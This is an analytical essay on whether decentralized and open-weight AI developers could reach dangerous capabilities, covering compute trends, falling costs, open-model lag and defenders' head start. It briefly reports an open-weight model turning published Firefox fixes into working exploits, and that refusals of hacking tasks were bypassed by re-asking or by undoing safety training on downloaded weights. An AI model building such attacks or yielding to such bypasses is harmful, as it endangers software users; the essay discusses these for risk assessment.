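Epoch AI doubts that diffuse developers can reach dangerous capability, and compares them with two large existing networks. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, uses people's spare computer time to simulate proteins. At its peak it was faster than the world's 500 best supercomputers combined. In 100 days at that speed it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network pays the owners of its machines, which are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data center of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

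From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training runs could grow between 50-fold and 5,000-fold. It thinks this leaves room for three to six years of rapid growth, but at 20-fold a year, decentralized runs would reach even 5,000-fold growth in less than three years. By then, the largest runs would have grown almost 100-fold, and decentralized ones would still be about 20 times smaller.

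Even that may be too optimistic. Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI models, and their owners bought them because they expected a profit. Folding@home set its record in 2020, when people wanted to help study the coronavirus, and an AI project that many people consider dangerous might attract fewer volunteers. Growth may already be slowing. A 20-fold increase in 2026 would have meant a run of more than 10^25 FLOP, but Covenant-72B, the record holder early in the year, took about 5 × 10^23, which was within the range Epoch AI had given for 2025.

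Jake Brukhman, who invests in decentralized AI, argues in Fair Observer that Epoch AI's growth rates show the gap will close and only the timing is uncertain. He leaves out Epoch AI's doubts about whether the growth can last. His better evidence is a training run that Pluralis carried out in June 2026 on thousands of graphics chips, some in gaming computers. The model had only 8 billion parameters, but the run widened the pool of people who could contribute.

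### Relative and absolute danger

Even if diffuse developers never catch up, they could still be dangerous, because not every danger depends on being ahead.

Some dangers depend on how far a model is ahead of others. Dominance through superintelligence, the fear behind MAIM, is one of these, because a model several years behind the best would not give anyone that power. Other dangers depend only on what the model can do. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen remains dangerous after better models come out.

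In software, an open-weight model has already proved dangerous while trailing the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China's Z.AI. Developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once. At the time, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

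The distinction between relative and absolute danger also applies to the Folding@home comparison. Epoch AI estimates that models become about three times cheaper to develop each year. Suppose that better training methods alone account for this, and that a volunteer network as large as Folding@home at its peak trains a model in 2030. Its 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025. Slow connections might waste five sixths of that, leaving about 8 × 10^26, compared with about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. The volunteers would be far behind the leading companies of 2030, but they would have roughly the effective training compute the richest companies had in 2025.

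### When a $1 billion capability would cost $1 million

How long a capability stays out of reach depends on how fast its cost falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. On a test of PhD-level science, for example, the cost of scoring 75 percent fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

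Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion today and a group has $1 million. The cost has to fall 1,000-fold before the group can afford it. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the formula for the compute gap gives a wait of 2.7 years, until the summer of 2029.

This assumes that the trend continues and applies to a dangerous capability as well as to test questions. It also assumes that the $1 billion is the cost of running a model, since Roodman and Bye did not measure the cost of training one. Other estimates give very different dates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that running costs fall between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted market prices for model quality and found that they only halved each year. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use far more text to reason through a problem.

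| What falls in cost | Fall per year | Wait until $1 billion becomes $1 million | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model, Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 2.7 years | Summer 2029 |
| Running a model, low estimate in *The Price of Progress* | 5-fold | 4.3 years | Early 2031 |
| Training a model, Epoch AI | 3-fold | 6.3 years | Early 2033 |
| Market price adjusted for quality, Zhu | 2-fold | 9.5 years | 2036 |
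| Price per completed task, Zhu | None | No end in sight | – |

Roodman and Bye's measure seems closest to what a group with one fixed aim would care about, because it follows the cheapest way to get a particular result. Zhu's rate is also quite uncertain, since leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by about two thirds. The cost of a serious attack may fall more slowly than the cost of answering test questions, which are short and have clear answers, because an attack takes many steps and any of them can fail.

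Roodman and Bye also found that costs fall fastest when a capability is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those points, a new capability still takes about 2.7 years to become 1,000 times cheaper. One that is two years old takes about another 4.5 years. Part of the fall may come from investors covering the losses of AI companies that sell below cost. A group that runs models on its own hardware would not get that subsidy.

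### Downloading a model instead of training one

Diffuse actors do not have to train a model if they can download one, so the cost of training matters less to many of them than how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of the best open-weight model from the first day the public could use a closed model that scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

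Other studies have used different tests. Hugging Face (2026) relied on an overall ranking, and its figures appear in the Chinese news report *Hugging Face报告* (凤凰网, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

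| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Hugging Face's figures, November 2026 | General ability | 2 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

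The lag is probably longer on private benchmarks because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All of these estimates also understate the distance to the strongest models if companies have better ones they have not released. That distance affects how dangerous diffuse developers are relative to the leading companies, but for their absolute danger it only means that companies reached a capability somewhat earlier than the public knew.

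A shrinking lag is easy to extrapolate too far. In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin, the founder of an AI company, plotted the gap between open and closed models and forecast that a frontier open model would come out on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dates predicted by extending growth rates and falling costs deserve the same caution.

Adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Prime Intellect, for example, started its 800-node run from a published model with 32 billion parameters. Developers have made more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series alone, according to 凤凰网.

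Adapting a model can also make it more dangerous. AISI notes that anyone who has a model's weights can often easily reverse its training to decline harmful requests. The institute's testers did not need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that occasionally refused hacking tasks, because asking again a few times was enough.

Running the strongest open models still takes expensive machines. Mozilla found in 2026 that the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading model on one widely used index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

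The capabilities of diffuse actors therefore depend heavily on a few companies that publish their models' weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since somebody has to pay for them. If the companies stopped publishing, diffuse developers would keep the models they had, but to go further they would have to train their own, and the 1,000-fold gap in compute would matter again. A government worried about the next release would also know which companies to approach.

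### AI systems that speed up research

Diffuse developers could also get around the need for state-scale resources by finding methods that use fewer of them, and AI systems increasingly help with that work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that OpenAI's spending on its own use of AI coding agents is rising sharply, and cites an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon be at work worldwide if they run on cheap models.

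If such agents raised the yearly fall in training costs from 3-fold to 10-fold, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost $1 million after three years instead of 6.3.

The large companies would benefit first, because they can run the most agents and have the chips to test the agents' ideas. Their lead could easily grow, which would make diffuse developers less dangerous relative to them, but diffuse developers would still become more dangerous in absolute terms as soon as the methods leaked or somebody published them. Diffuse developers could also use open-weight agents to look for these methods themselves.

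A small group cannot yet have AI models do all of its work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave its own staff's work to six models, including the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index, and none met its standard for an employee.

### The defenders' head start

The usual reply is that defenders get every capability first. While open-weight models catch up, banks, hospitals and software companies can use stronger closed models to find and fix their weaknesses, so attackers who later use the open models face better defenses. If this is right, the danger from an open model depends partly on how well prepared its targets are, and not only on what the model can do.

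AISI likewise calls the lag preparation time, but found it was getting shorter. Open models were 6 to 10 months behind closed models in cybersecurity through most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind by the summer of 2026. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open model had reached the level of the best closed models from roughly March or April. By that estimate, defenders had about half a year to prepare for attackers using models that capable.

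Whether a half-year lag is enough depends on how fast organizations fix their weak systems. If they fix a fifth of the remaining ones each month, 51 percent are still weak after three months and 21 percent after seven, so a longer lag helps slow defenders a good deal but doesn't make them safe.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives both sides of the argument over open releases. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used an open model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes open releases of dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

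Delangue's point is strongest where one fix protects everyone, as when a cloud company repairs its own servers. Papadatos is right about organizations that must install each fix themselves. A head start also helps less against a pathogen, because defenders who foresee the attack still have to manufacture tests and vaccines.

The Firefox attacks did not depend on the lag, because the published fixes showed where the flaws were and GLM-5.3 did not have to discover them. If the browser's developers had used a stronger model to find more flaws, they would have published more fixes for attackers to study. The defenders needed a shorter delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.
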